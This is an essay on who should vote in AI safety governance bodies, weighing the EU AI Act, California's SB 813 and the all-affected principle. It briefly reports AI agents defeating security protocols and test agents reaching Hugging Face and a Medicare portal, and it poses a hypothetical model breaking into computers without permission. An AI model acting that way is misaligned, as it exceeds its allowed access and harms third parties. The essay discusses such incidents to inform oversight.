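# Which affected parties should vote in AI safety governance bodies

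## What these bodies decide and who votes in them now

An AI safety governance body is an organisation that sets, tests or enforces safety rules for artificial intelligence systems. Some are part of government, such as the European Commission's AI Office, and others are associations of firms. Much of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, because a fault in one such model can affect every business and person that relies on it. A fault could hurt far more people than have a say in the rules. There is no settled answer on whether this is a defect or, if it is, which of the people without a say should vote.

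### The decisions

These bodies decide which dangers to test for (such as help with a biological weapon or break-ins to computer networks), how to measure them and what result counts as a failure. They also set release conditions based on the results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argued in a June 2026 essay that the authorities should block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails, following the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted his essay in *SB 813* (2026), which examined a much milder Californian bill.

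Incident rules set what a developer must report when something goes wrong, and how fast. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A group of experts who advised the governor wanted 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Audit rules set who may inspect a developer, with what access and at whose expense. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the firms that hire them. The experts suggested that the state consider assigning the auditors itself. For penalties, Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, as frontier models can) up to 3% of its worldwide annual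 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These decisions all involve value judgments as well as technical ones. A 48-hour deadline gives the state 13 more days to warn others, but it takes engineers away from the repair in the middle of a crisis. Test results can inform this choice, but someone still has to decide whose loss matters more, and claims to a vote arise from that decision.

### Six forms of influence

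A party can affect such a decision without voting on it, and talk of "participation" tends to run several different powers together.

A vote is a choice that counts toward a binding decision. Under Article 98 of the AI Act, for example, a committee of member states votes on the detailed rules that the Commission drafts to carry out the Act. If the committee rejects a draft, the Commission may not adopt it unless an appeal committee of the same states lets it through.

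A veto lets one party block a decision alone. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used his in October 2025 against AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Two-thirds of each house can override the governor's veto, and he cannot enact a bill on his own.

A non-voting seat lets its holder attend and speak. The European Commission's AI Office has one on the AI Board, the EU's committee of national representatives. Consultation is weaker still, because the body asks for views and then decides by itself. The current version of California's bill SB 813 requires a state agency to consult "as appropriate" before it sets the criteria for AI auditors.

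A right of appeal comes after the decision. In November 2026, Californian officials proposed letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites an Anadolu Agency report. Under the proposal, the developer could then ask a court to suspend the order, but the model would stay off in the meantime.

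Compensation pays an injured person for harm but gives them no part in the decision that led to it. It can still depend on the other powers. An early version of SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models, and courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Whoever controlled certification would have had partial control over other people's claims to compensation. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide it.

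### Who votes today

The European Union has the most elaborate arrangement. Article 65 of the AI Act gives each of the 27 member states one representative on the AI Board, so Malta has as many seats as Germany. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority, which is 18 votes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, attends as an observer.

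The Board's powers matter more than its membership. Under Article 66, it advises the Commission and the member states, mostly through opinions and recommendations. It cannot hold back a model, but under Article 93 the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it may fine a developer who refuses. Member states on the Board can therefore vote on an opinion about a dangerous model but not on whether to recall it.

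Groups outside government can take part through an Advisory Forum (Article 67), which has no binding vote either. The Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Members can come from industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, civil society and academia. The EU's fundamental rights agency, its cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations have permanent places. An insurer could join as industry and a residents' association as civil society, but only if the Commission appointed them.

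The Scientific Panel (Article 68) consists of experts with no ties to AI providers, who advise the AI Office. Its strongest power is to issue a "qualified alert" (Article 90), a formal warning to the Commission that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission decides whether to act on the alert.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Membership is limited to firms that build frontier models, and nobody else has a vote. The members exchange information about dangers and publish voluntary safety practices, but they cannot use the Forum to fine one another or stop a release. Practices that only developers agreed on could still enter public rules, because SB 813 directs the Californian agency to consider best practices that AI developers have published when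 it writes its own criteria.

California itself came close to a body with seats for several affected groups. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) begin with the private certifiers, under the name of "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", which the state's Attorney General would have designated for three years at a time. By June 2026 the bill had a public commission of seven instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out its membership:

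| Seat on the proposed commission | Who would have filled it |
|---|---|
| Business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor's appointee |
| Business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor's appointee |
| Academic with experience of AI safety research | Governor's appointee |
| Civil society | Governor's appointee |
| Workers' legal and economic interests | Governor's appointee |
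| California Board of Accountancy | Its president or a designee |
| Attorney General | The Attorney General or a designee |

Deployers, the organisations that use someone else's AI system in their own work or products, would have competed with developers for the two business seats. Insurers had no seat, and neither did host communities, the people who live near facilities such as data centres. The seat labels also make the commission look more pluralistic than it was, since the governor would have picked five of the seven members, enough for a simple majority. For that reason, Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to share the appointments, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to give the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee one each. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health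 care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

The legislature then removed the commission from the bill. The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces in full, creates no board and so no seats. The Government Operations Agency, whose secretary the governor appoints subject to confirmation by the state Senate, decides which auditors qualify as "independent verification organizations". Under section 8898.2, the agency should consult auditors, universities, developers, deployers, consumer, labour and civil society organisations, public agencies, standards bodies and any other "relevant stakeholders" it chooses. Insurers and host communities would have to be included under that last category.

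The section also requires working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. No other group is guaranteed a place. The agency must report the working groups' findings to the legislature but need not follow them. A separate law created an e-Safety Advisory Commission, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Earlier drafts of SB 813 would have given the standards work to that commission, but the signed text gives it no role.

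SB 813 does not require developers to undergo an audit. Within days, Newsom sought further action in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security protocols. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the order moved the deadline for the auditor criteria up from January 2028 to May 2027. It also convened the experts whose advice went into the November proposals.

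Those proposals would change what the state decides far more than who decides it. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory baseline standards set by the state for all AI companies, compulsory independent testing, the shutdown power and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Three professors and a former White House chief digital officer advised on them as experts, not as delegates of affected groups. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and its members could not introduce new bills before 7 December 2026.

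### Heard, but not counted

Outside government too, people who build AI systems mostly consult the people affected, at least in the projects researchers have counted. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) searched computing research for AI projects that used participatory methods. They found 80 and coded each for why people took part, what participants could change, who chose them and how they gave their views.

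All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. Only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model itself, for instance the features it uses or the threshold at which it flags a case. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 did so once. One of the 12 researchers whom the team interviewed said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours". No project let participants reject AI as the solution, though this result partly reflects how the sample was collected, since a search for AI projects would be unlikely to find one that ended without an AI system.

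These were design projects, and a safety regulator might behave better. Still, judging by the counts, people tend to give others little say in a decision when no rule requires them to share it.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) classifies 39 of the 131 participatory AI projects in its atlas as community-led and only six as public consultation, which seems to show the opposite. But the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions, which excludes much token consultation, and Mushkani cautions that the figures describe the collection, not the field. Even among these projects, only three were labelled "co-governance", the category that sounds closest to a shared vote.

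*To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes consultative engagement, which gathers input for a decision someone else makes, from governance authority, which is binding. The distinction goes back at least to Sherry Arnstein, an urban planner who in 1969 ranked citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder, from manipulation to citizen control, and dismissed the middle rungs as tokenism. The essay's author is helping to build a crisis-reporting system in Malawi in which community councils are to oversee data, updates and deployment. He or she acknowledges that travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than AI development budgets usually allow, and that an emergency may require action before a council can meet.

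Some laws require consultation. Article 35(9) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that plans high-risk processing of personal data to seek the views of the people concerned, but only "where appropriate". Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, but not to ask for their views.

Kaminski's *Voices In, Voices Out* examines several binding laws and voluntary codes that bring affected people into AI governance. She takes seriously the case for involving them, both for democratic accountability and for good regulatory design, but finds that none of the laws adequately provides the transparency and expertise they would need to participate effectively. The same criticism applies to SB 813, which lets auditors redact parts of their annual reports to protect trade secrets or security and offers no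 money or technical help to the groups that the agency consults. A nurses' union could tell the agency that it is worried about a model, but would struggle to say which test was too weak.

### A decision about 60 days

Suppose a standards body, unlike most of those above, can make decisions that bind developers. Its testers have examined a new frontier model before release. In nearly every trial the model kept to its task, but in a few it broke into a computer it had no permission to access. The developer has a fix, and the testers want 60 more days to find out whether it works. The body must decide whether to delay the release, and five groups claim the right to vote.

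In a two-month delay, developers would lose sales and perhaps their lead over a rival. Deployers are divided, since a software company may have promised its customers a product that runs on the new model, while a hospital may worry about the records the model could reach. Insurers who cover losses from AI would face many claims at once if the same fault affected many customers. Host communities live near the data centres that run the model and put up with their noise and their demand for power and water, and a delay may only postpone some of this. The general public includes people who will never knowingly use the model but whose bank it might break into, as well as patients who would benefit from having it two months sooner.

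Under present rules, hardly any of the affected parties would take part in the decision. In the EU, the Commission could ask the developer to restrict the model, with or without an opinion from the member states. In California, the developer would decide, because SB 813 gives officials no power to order a delay and the shutdown power in the November proposals requires compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, which a few bad trials might not provide.

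The outcome of a vote depends on the body's default rule as well as its membership. If a developer may release a model unless the body objects, a tied vote allows the release, and the power to veto objections would benefit the developer. If the developer needs the body's permission, a tie holds the model back for the 60 days, and the power to veto permission is most useful to whoever fears the model most.

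## The claim that everyone affected should have a vote

All five groups in the dispute over the 60-day delay could appeal to what political theorists call the all-affected principle, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. This loose version commits them to little because it doesn't specify what counts as being affected or whether a "say" has to be a vote.

An early version of this claim appears in the Roman emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the maxim to private law, where it required all the guardians of a ward to agree before their guardianship could end. So it began as a rule for a few people who already shared a responsibility, and it gave each of them a veto.

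The modern version comes from Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, who wrote in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. He thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw difficulties, which *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) recounts. School and zoning decisions affect different residents of the same city, so each kind of decision might need its own list of voters. People who pay more tax could claim more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because those elections affect his country.

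In their introduction to a volume on the principle, Fung and Gray think that some of these apparent absurdities may be advantages. They cite a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere, which gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. The harmed countries have no vote in Texas, so they send spies and soldiers. A developer that releases a frontier model in California could likewise help or harm people who have no vote there.

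The principle also seems to solve a puzzle that Frederick Whelan, another political theorist, named the boundary problem in 1983. Democracy requires a defined group of voters, but the group cannot vote on its own membership until someone has decided who may take part in that vote. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries.

Arrhenius disagrees in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. He imagines a US referendum on whether to test nuclear weapons over the Nevada desert or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout only onto Mexicans. Americans choose the border. Every citizen could vote and the count was fair, yet the result hardly seems democratic, and the natural explanation is that the wrong people voted. If votes belong to the people a decision affects, membership depends on a fact about the decision, not on an earlier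 vote.

### From interests to a vote

Written out in full, the argument for the principle goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone's interests matter, and they matter equally.
2. A decision that helps some people and harms others should take all their interests into account.
3. People judge and defend their own interests better than others do it for them.
4. So the people whose interests a decision affects should have influence over it.
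5. That influence should take the form of a vote.

Few people in this debate would deny the first premise, but its relevance depends on what democracy is for. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, finds the all-affected principle natural if democracy is a way of adding up interests. But some theorists value democracy because large groups tend to reach correct answers. On their view, as Arrhenius points out, votes should go to people who are more likely than chance to be right, whether or not the decision affects them. A safety body has to answer factual questions and also weigh interests. Whether the developer's fix works is a factual question, and an engineer with nothing at stake may be the best person to answer it. The first premise applies to deciding how much a two-month delay is worth, because that depends on whose interests count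 and how much.

A conscientious official could satisfy the second premise without asking anyone to vote. According to Fung and Gray, two contributors to the volume make this point. Joseph Carens, who writes about immigration, argues that what a state decides matters more than who takes part in deciding. Anna Stilz adds that voting can fail the people who most need protection. The Navajo, for example, may lack the votes to protect themselves in the much larger American electorate, and firm rights might serve them better. Similarly, if a rule kept medical records safe, patients would have little to complain about even if none of them had voted for it.

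The argument therefore depends on the third premise to get from concern for people's interests to giving them a share in the decision. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, discusses Whelan's suggestion that the principle might follow from utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most happiness. The reasoning is that if people are the best judges of their own happiness, they should take part in decisions that affect it. Arrhenius is sceptical because excluding some people could increase total happiness if those who remained gained more than the excluded lost. He prefers to defend democracy as a fair distribution of power, a defence that doesn't depend on total happiness.

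The premise also covers only what is at stake for each person, and a safety body needs to know the probabilities too. A patient knows better than any official how two more months without a treatment would affect her, but she has no special knowledge of how often the model breaks into other computers.

Someone could accept all this and still reject the fifth premise. *Defining the demos* (2012) objects that only agents, beings that can act and choose, can have votes, and many beings with interests are not agents. An infant has interests but cannot cast a ballot, so having an interest at stake cannot be enough for a vote. Competent adults can vote, but there are many other forms of influence, and the argument so far doesn't show why theirs should take the form of a vote.

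The same gap appears when writers apply the principle to AI. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) claim that every individual and community affected by AI systems has a "Right to AI", which means helping to govern those systems and not just complaining about their results. They want local AI councils, public audits and cooperatively managed data. They argue partly that democratic theories require decisions affecting the public to include input from the people concerned. But a consultation would provide that input, which is much less than a share in governing. Mushkani and colleagues recognise that participation without power can be a sham, but also allow that fields such as health care may need technical oversight that limits participation.

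Evidence that people with only weaker forms of influence end up unprotected would complete the argument, and there is some. In the AI design projects that Delgado and colleagues counted, participants rarely had any say in what the system was for. That is a reason to distrust consultation, but it doesn't show that every affected person needs a vote.

### Why the list of voters keeps growing

Suppose the argument succeeds, and the safety body tries to give a vote to everyone affected by its decision on the delay. The political philosopher Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article why this is harder than it looks. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a delay would hurt only the patients waiting for the model, and that an immediate release would hurt only the bank customers whose accounts the model might break into.

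The obvious reading of the claim is that the people whom the decision actually harms should vote. The patients would choose release, which harms the bank customers, and the bank customers would choose delay, which harms the patients. Whichever group votes, the other should have voted instead. This happens because who is affected depends on what the body decides, which in turn depends on who votes.

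Including both groups solves that problem. Lagerspetz (2015) uses a similar two-person case in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* and concludes that any adequate version of the principle must include everyone whose interests depend on either option. But whoever chooses the options also has power over the result. The body might have considered a release to hospitals only, a six-month delay or a permanent ban, and each would affect other people, who therefore seem to have a claim to a vote as well.

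*Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) applies the principle to everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", which includes nearly everybody. As Lagerspetz notes, anyone could spend a dollar or an hour on something else, so people all over the world have a potential interest in how each dollar or hour is used. In a 2007 article, Goodin accepted that, ideally, almost every person alive would vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made.

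Goodin doesn't expect a worldwide electorate to come about, given the strength of existing states and the barriers of language. He also allows that it might be morally undesirable while people's sympathies remain as limited as they are. He treats it as an ideal for real institutions to approximate.

Lagerspetz thinks this defeats the principle's purpose. People turned to it to find out where to draw boundaries, and Goodin's version implies that ideally there should be none. It is also unclear what a good approximation would be. If the whole world cannot vote on something, a national electorate isn't necessarily the next best choice, since whatever made the worldwide vote a bad idea might count against the national one too, and a town might do better than either.

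Arrhenius tries to stop the expansion early. He is answering David Miller, a political philosopher who raised the same circularity, and he uses two groups and two policies. The numbers measure how well each group does:

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Difference between the policies | 5 | 10 |

Policy 2 would not change group Y's position, so Miller would say that Y is affected only if policy 1 wins. Arrhenius replies that Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, because a party's stake is the difference between how it would fare under each option. That difference can be calculated without knowing the result. He would count only the options actually under consideration, which excludes people who would have had a stake only in some other choice.

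This reply succeeds for a single decision with fixed options. It doesn't answer Goodin's point about the agenda, because people excluded from the vote may also have had no part in choosing the options. This problem is easier to handle for a safety body than for a government, because the body's founding law can limit its agenda and therefore who needs a vote. If the law lets the body delay a release but not raise taxes or close a hospital, nobody needs a vote in it merely because higher taxes or a hospital closure would affect them. The harder question of who should set the agenda then arises for the legislature that writes the law, which people abroad usually had no part in electing.

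Whelan saw a different regress. Before the affected people can vote, someone must determine who they are. If that decision has to be democratic too, it requires an earlier vote among the people it affects, and so on without end. Arrhenius answers that the matter should be settled by a theory of which effects count, together with evidence about consequences, rather than by a vote. In his 2004 draft he also thought the regress would end anyway once everyone was included. He later withdrew this claim because nothing guarantees that the group grows at each step.

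His main answer is convincing as philosophy, but an institution still needs someone to apply the theory. Under SB 813, the California agency decides which other "relevant stakeholders" to consult. A group it overlooks can appeal to the correct theory of affected interests only if someone has the authority to hear the appeal.

Including too many people instead of too few might avoid these difficulties. Goodin thinks this does no harm, because if people vote only on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and make no difference to the result. Lagerspetz objects that real voters act on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices. If a decision affected 1,000 people in an electorate with a million others, he argues, the million could outvote the thousand.

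The idea fails even if the million do vote at random, as if each tossed a coin. The gap between the two sides will exceed 1,000 votes about a third of the time, and half of those gaps will favour the side that the affected people oppose. Even if all 1,000 affected people agreed, they would therefore lose about one vote in six by chance. The extra voters do no harm only if they don't vote. People who live beside a data centre would therefore have good reason to object if the whole world could vote on how much local water the centre uses.

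### Suitors and a moose

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to the principle in 1974, arguing that a decision can affect people deeply without giving them any claim to vote on it. In his best-known example, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to all four, and to anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries.

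Nozick also discusses Thidwick, a moose in a children's story who has many smaller animals living in his antlers. Thidwick wants to cross a lake to find more food. Nozick asks whether he must stay because the animals vote against the move, and plainly expects the answer to be no.

The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström extends this worry to decisions in general. Everyone makes many decisions that affect other people, and if the people affected were entitled to make those decisions collectively, little individual freedom would remain.

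Arrhenius thinks that the principle can survive these objections. The woman's interest in choosing her own husband is so basic that she should have a veto. The suitors may still have some influence, because they can plead their case, though she can ignore them. He is less sympathetic to Thidwick. If the lodgers were conscious and competent, and the crossing would kill them but bring Thidwick only greener grass, perhaps they should even have a veto.

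If these replies are right, a person's claim to a vote depends on the size of the effect, the kind of interest affected, and what others have at stake. In AI, the suitors' closest counterparts may be the developer's rivals. A competitor could lose half its customers to a better model, but it has no right to keep those customers and so no claim to vote against the release. The developer is more like Thidwick. Its interest in selling a product two months sooner is legitimate but commercial, and some of the people at risk never agreed to deal with it.

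*Defining the demos* suggests first asking what people may permissibly do, and only then who should decide. The woman may refuse all four men because none of them has a right to marry her. A developer may not release a model that will break into other people's computers, and a law against it would protect those people without giving them a vote. This approach works well when the danger is clear. In the 60-day case it isn't, because the model misbehaved in only a few trials and nobody knows whether the fix works. Someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable, so it matters again who decides.

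### Narrower versions

Many defenders of the principle respond to such cases by narrowing it, for example by counting only important interests. The most precise version that Lagerspetz can construct gives competent adults an equal right to participate if and only if a decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. This should exclude what philosophers call nosy preferences, such as distress at what the neighbours read or do in bed. In the volume that Fung and Gray introduce, Mark Warren gives special weight to self-development and self-determination, while Sean Gray emphasises protection from domination.

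Whoever writes such a list can include or exclude whole groups by how they word it. Lagerspetz thinks it obvious that only harms can give someone a right to participate. If so, bank customers would have a claim in the 60-day case, but patients hoping for better treatment might not, because the delay would only withhold a benefit from them. This would bias the vote toward delay before anyone had considered the merits. The measure Arrhenius uses avoids this bias because it counts both lost benefits and harms as differences between the options.

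Another way to narrow the principle is to look for repeated effects. In his chapter for the same volume, Goodin argues that political authority should follow the density of people's dealings with one another, which once matched geography fairly well but no longer does. This is a sensible guide to who belongs in a standing body, because it avoids drawing up a new list of voters for each decision. But in AI it would favour firms that buy from developers every week over a person whose bank account a model breaks into once, and who may never have dealt with the developer before.

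The most popular reply is to include everyone affected but give some of them less than a vote. As examples, Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at a council meeting and a legal duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. Carol Gould, another contributor, thinks that outsiders need some democratic input into decisions that affect them, though not necessarily an equal share. This reply deals easily with the suitors. But if almost any influence is enough, the groups that the Commission appoints to the EU's Advisory Forum already have it, and the principle no longer supports the claim that they should vote.

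Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the principle that fits this result. In their view, when a decision harms the important interests of people who have no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The investigation may find that those people need either a vote or an enforceable right. Laura Valentini reaches a similar position in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), arguing that no single rule settles every case. She rejects the all-affected principle as a general answer, along with its main rival, the all-subjected principle, which would give a say to those whom a decision binds or coerces.

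Terry Macdonald, writing in the same volume about global institutions, keeps the principle but starts from existing organisations instead of an ideal electorate. For example, governments are often more beholden to mining companies than to the people who live near the mines. As Fung and Gray summarise her argument, those residents are entitled to bypass their governments and take part directly in regulating the companies.

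Macdonald asks whether taking part in an organisation would give affected people any real power to advance their interests, so she doesn't want all of them included in every organisation. If a company has neither the will nor the means to protect a river, a place in its meetings does little for the people downstream, who may gain more from a separate regulator. By the same test, a bank customer would gain little from a seat on the Frontier Model Forum, which cannot stop a release, and much more from a vote in a body that can. Macdonald accepts that starting from existing institutions may strengthen unjust ones. But her version is the most useful of these for designing a safety body because it requires the designer to check what a seat would allow its holder to do before deciding who should have it.

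### Small chances of grave harm

The model will never harm most of the people with an interest in the 60-day decision. They face a chance of harm, perhaps a very small one, and it isn't obvious that facing a small chance of harm counts as being affected.

The Barsebäck nuclear power station is a good test. It stood on the south coast of Sweden, across the water from Copenhagen, and the whole city lay within 40 kilometres of it. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site. Arrhenius points out that the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the site, the maintenance rules or the decision to close the plant, although they would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident.

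No such accident happened. If only actual harm counted, the Danes would have had no claim to a say in the plant's safety until after it failed. The wording of the principle can hide this problem. Goodin includes people who will "probably" be affected, and Lagerspetz those who are "likely" to be. These terms exclude the Danes if the effect is a reactor accident, which they were never likely to suffer, but include them if it is living with the danger of one, which they were certain to do. The second reading is better because people vote before the outcome is known, when they have only the danger to go on. People also treat danger as a real burden when they pay to insure against it.

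The obvious objection is that nearly everything we do puts somebody at slight risk. Every car journey does, but the people it endangers don't get to vote on it. One response is to ignore risks below some threshold. Arrhenius would instead match each person's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake, so most people would have almost no influence over most decisions.

These responses give different results when a small risk falls on a great many people. Suppose that releasing the model raises each living person's risk of death by one in a million. A threshold of one in 100,000, applied to each person separately, would exclude everyone, even though the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is 8,000. Scaled influence avoids this mistake, because 8 billion tiny claims still add up to a large one. The figures are the same whether the danger is scattered deaths or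 a one-in-a-million chance of a single catastrophe that kills everyone.

So a catastrophic risk can give every living person a claim to some influence, but only over decisions that change the risk. As in the case of groups X and Y, the claim depends on the difference between the options. The 60-day delay could make everybody safer if the testers would find a dangerous fault in that time, but it might make almost no difference to anyone if a rival is about to release a model with the same fault. The possibility that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe doesn't by itself entitle everyone to vote on every decision about it.

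Someone also has to estimate the risk, which is fairly easy for car journeys because there is a long record of accidents. A new model has no such record, and the developer, which holds much of the evidence, benefits from a low estimate. If people gained or lost their votes according to the estimate, whoever supplied it could influence who voted. A body would do better to fix its membership in advance for a class of decisions than to recalculate it from a disputed probability each time.

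Even with a good estimate of the total risk, it may be unclear who will suffer. Melissa Lane, as Fung and Gray describe her chapter in the volume, uses the risk of harm to identify the people climate change affects most and argues that they should have more influence. With floods and rising temperatures, one can at least say roughly where the danger is greatest.

AI incidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to identify the affected parties in advance. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In another incident, agents under test reached an Australian Medicare portal. Someone listing the affected parties before the tests would have started with the developer and its customers, and would have had little reason to include an Australian health service.

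The victims were easy to name afterwards, but a right to vote has to exist before the decision. In advance, only a very large class can be identified: people and organisations with computers that an AI agent might reach, each with a small chance of being next. They share a real claim to influence, which supports giving a vote to someone who represents the whole class. Hugging Face has no better claim to a seat than any other organisation with a server.

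## Other grounds for a vote, tested on legal cases

A small chance of harm is hard to measure, but some people can claim a vote without showing that a particular decision is likely to hurt them. A developer can claim one because it has to obey the safety body's rules, and a citizen because their government set the body up. A firm that pays the body's fees can ask for a say in how they are spent.

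American judges have weighed all these claims, mostly in disputes about towns and irrigation. Their rulings decide only what the US Constitution allows in public elections. Those rulings would not have stopped California from appointing the seven commissioners in the June 2026 version of SB 813, for example, because a state need not hold elections for such posts. But the judges explained why particular outsiders should or shouldn't vote, and many of their reasons also apply to an AI safety body.

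### Having to obey

The all-subjected principle, which gives a say to people whom a decision binds or coerces, appeals to those who find the all-affected principle too generous. If a town approves a shopping centre, shopkeepers in the next town may lose customers, but nobody has ordered them to do anything. People who must obey a law or be punished, but have no vote on it, have a special complaint that others rule them.

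Theorists disagree about how many people this covers. Arash Abizadeh, a political philosopher, argued in 2008 that a state coerces foreigners when it keeps them out by force, and so owes them a say in its border policy. David Miller replied that a closed border only prevents people from entering one country, whereas coercion makes a person do a particular thing. By Miller's test, a 60-day delay would not coerce a developer, which could keep selling its older models. That seems too lenient, because the developer would wait only to avoid a penalty. Goodin has pointed out that states also claim power over some acts committed abroad, which could make the all-subjected electorate almost as large as the all-affected one. The EU's AI Act already binds American developers that sell models in Europe, although Americans have no vote in the EU.

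*Holt Civic Club v. City of Tuscaloosa*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1978, concerned residents of Holt, a small, largely rural community just outside Tuscaloosa, Alabama. State law extended the police and sanitary rules of any city with at least 6,000 inhabitants to everyone within three miles of its limits. About 66,000 people lived in Tuscaloosa, and between 16,000 and 17,000 lived in the ring around it. The city's court could try the ring's residents for breaking city rules, and the city could charge their businesses up to half the normal rate for licences, but they could not vote in city elections.

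A civic association and seven residents sued under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which forbids a state to treat people unequally without a good enough reason. They lost by six votes to three.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, thought that their argument "proves too much". A city that allows a factory or a rubbish dump at its edge may affect the people just outside more than any of its police rules do, yet nobody thinks this entitles them to vote in the city. He saw little sense in giving outsiders the vote for one kind of effect and refusing it for the other. The Court had never required a government to give votes to people living outside its borders, and it did not do so in Holt.

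Justice William Brennan, in dissent, called the difference between people in the ring and people further out "crystal-clear", because Tuscaloosa could fine the first group but its actions merely affected the second. The ring's residents had listed the city rules that applied to them, which covered plumbing, wells, mosquito control, speed limits, obscene films and nude swimming. Brennan accused the majority of giving geography a magical importance. Alabama made people in the ring obey the city's rules but let only those inside the city limits vote, and the Court never explained why the vote should stop there.

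Brennan has the stronger argument. A city's dump may do more damage than its speed limit, but the city claims a right to obedience only for the speed limit. Even the majority suggested that it might decide differently if a city took over its surroundings "in all but name". It pointed out that Tuscaloosa could not tax, zone or compulsorily purchase property in the ring. Brennan replied that the Court gave no standard for deciding when people were "governed enough" to vote. He was right, but he needs such a standard too, because a tourist has to obey the local speed limit for an afternoon and hardly anyone thinks she should help elect the mayor.

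Philosophers have not found a clear line between being governed and being affected either. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that even the most credible account of what it is to be subject to the law has serious difficulties. They suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which they think has to supplement it anyway. Rehnquist also denied that being governed and being affected were fundamentally different. He used the similarity to argue against giving either group a vote, but it could equally support enfranchising both.

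For a safety body, the principle produces an odd electorate. Developers would vote because the body's rules bind them, but the people the rules protect, such as the bank customers and patients in the 60-day case, would not, because the rules don't require them to do anything. A defender can answer that the principle exists for people, who have their own lives to run, and not for companies, which don't. This answer is sound, but it only takes away the developers' votes without giving any to the public.

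Some members of the public would be subject to the body less obviously, because it could change their legal rights. The private certifiers in the early version of SB 813, for example, would have changed what an injured person had to prove in court, even if she had never heard of them. Her position is close to Holt's, and it gives her a claim that does not depend on how likely the injury was. But that claim covers only rules that change her legal rights, and a decision to spend 60 more days on tests would not change them.

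Justice John Paul Stevens joined the majority in Holt but gave a better reason for the result than the city limits. The residents helped elect both the state legislature that created the arrangement and the county government responsible for their schools, parks and hospitals. A suburb could hire a nearby city to police it without gaining a vote in that city. In Stevens's view, the legislature had in effect signed such a contract on everybody's behalf. He admitted that choosing a contract differs from having one imposed.

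The same reasoning could justify a national AI safety body on which few people vote. Citizens elect the legislature, and the legislature can limit the body's powers or abolish it. The argument fails for people abroad, who don't elect that legislature, and for a private association that no legislature created. Even for citizens, it may justify restricted votes too easily. In an earlier case about school elections, which Brennan cited, the Court had said that a restricted vote deserves equally strict review when a fairly elected legislature designed it. A majority can neglect a small group when it elects the legislature, and the legislature can then neglect the same group when it assigns seats on the body.

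### Belonging

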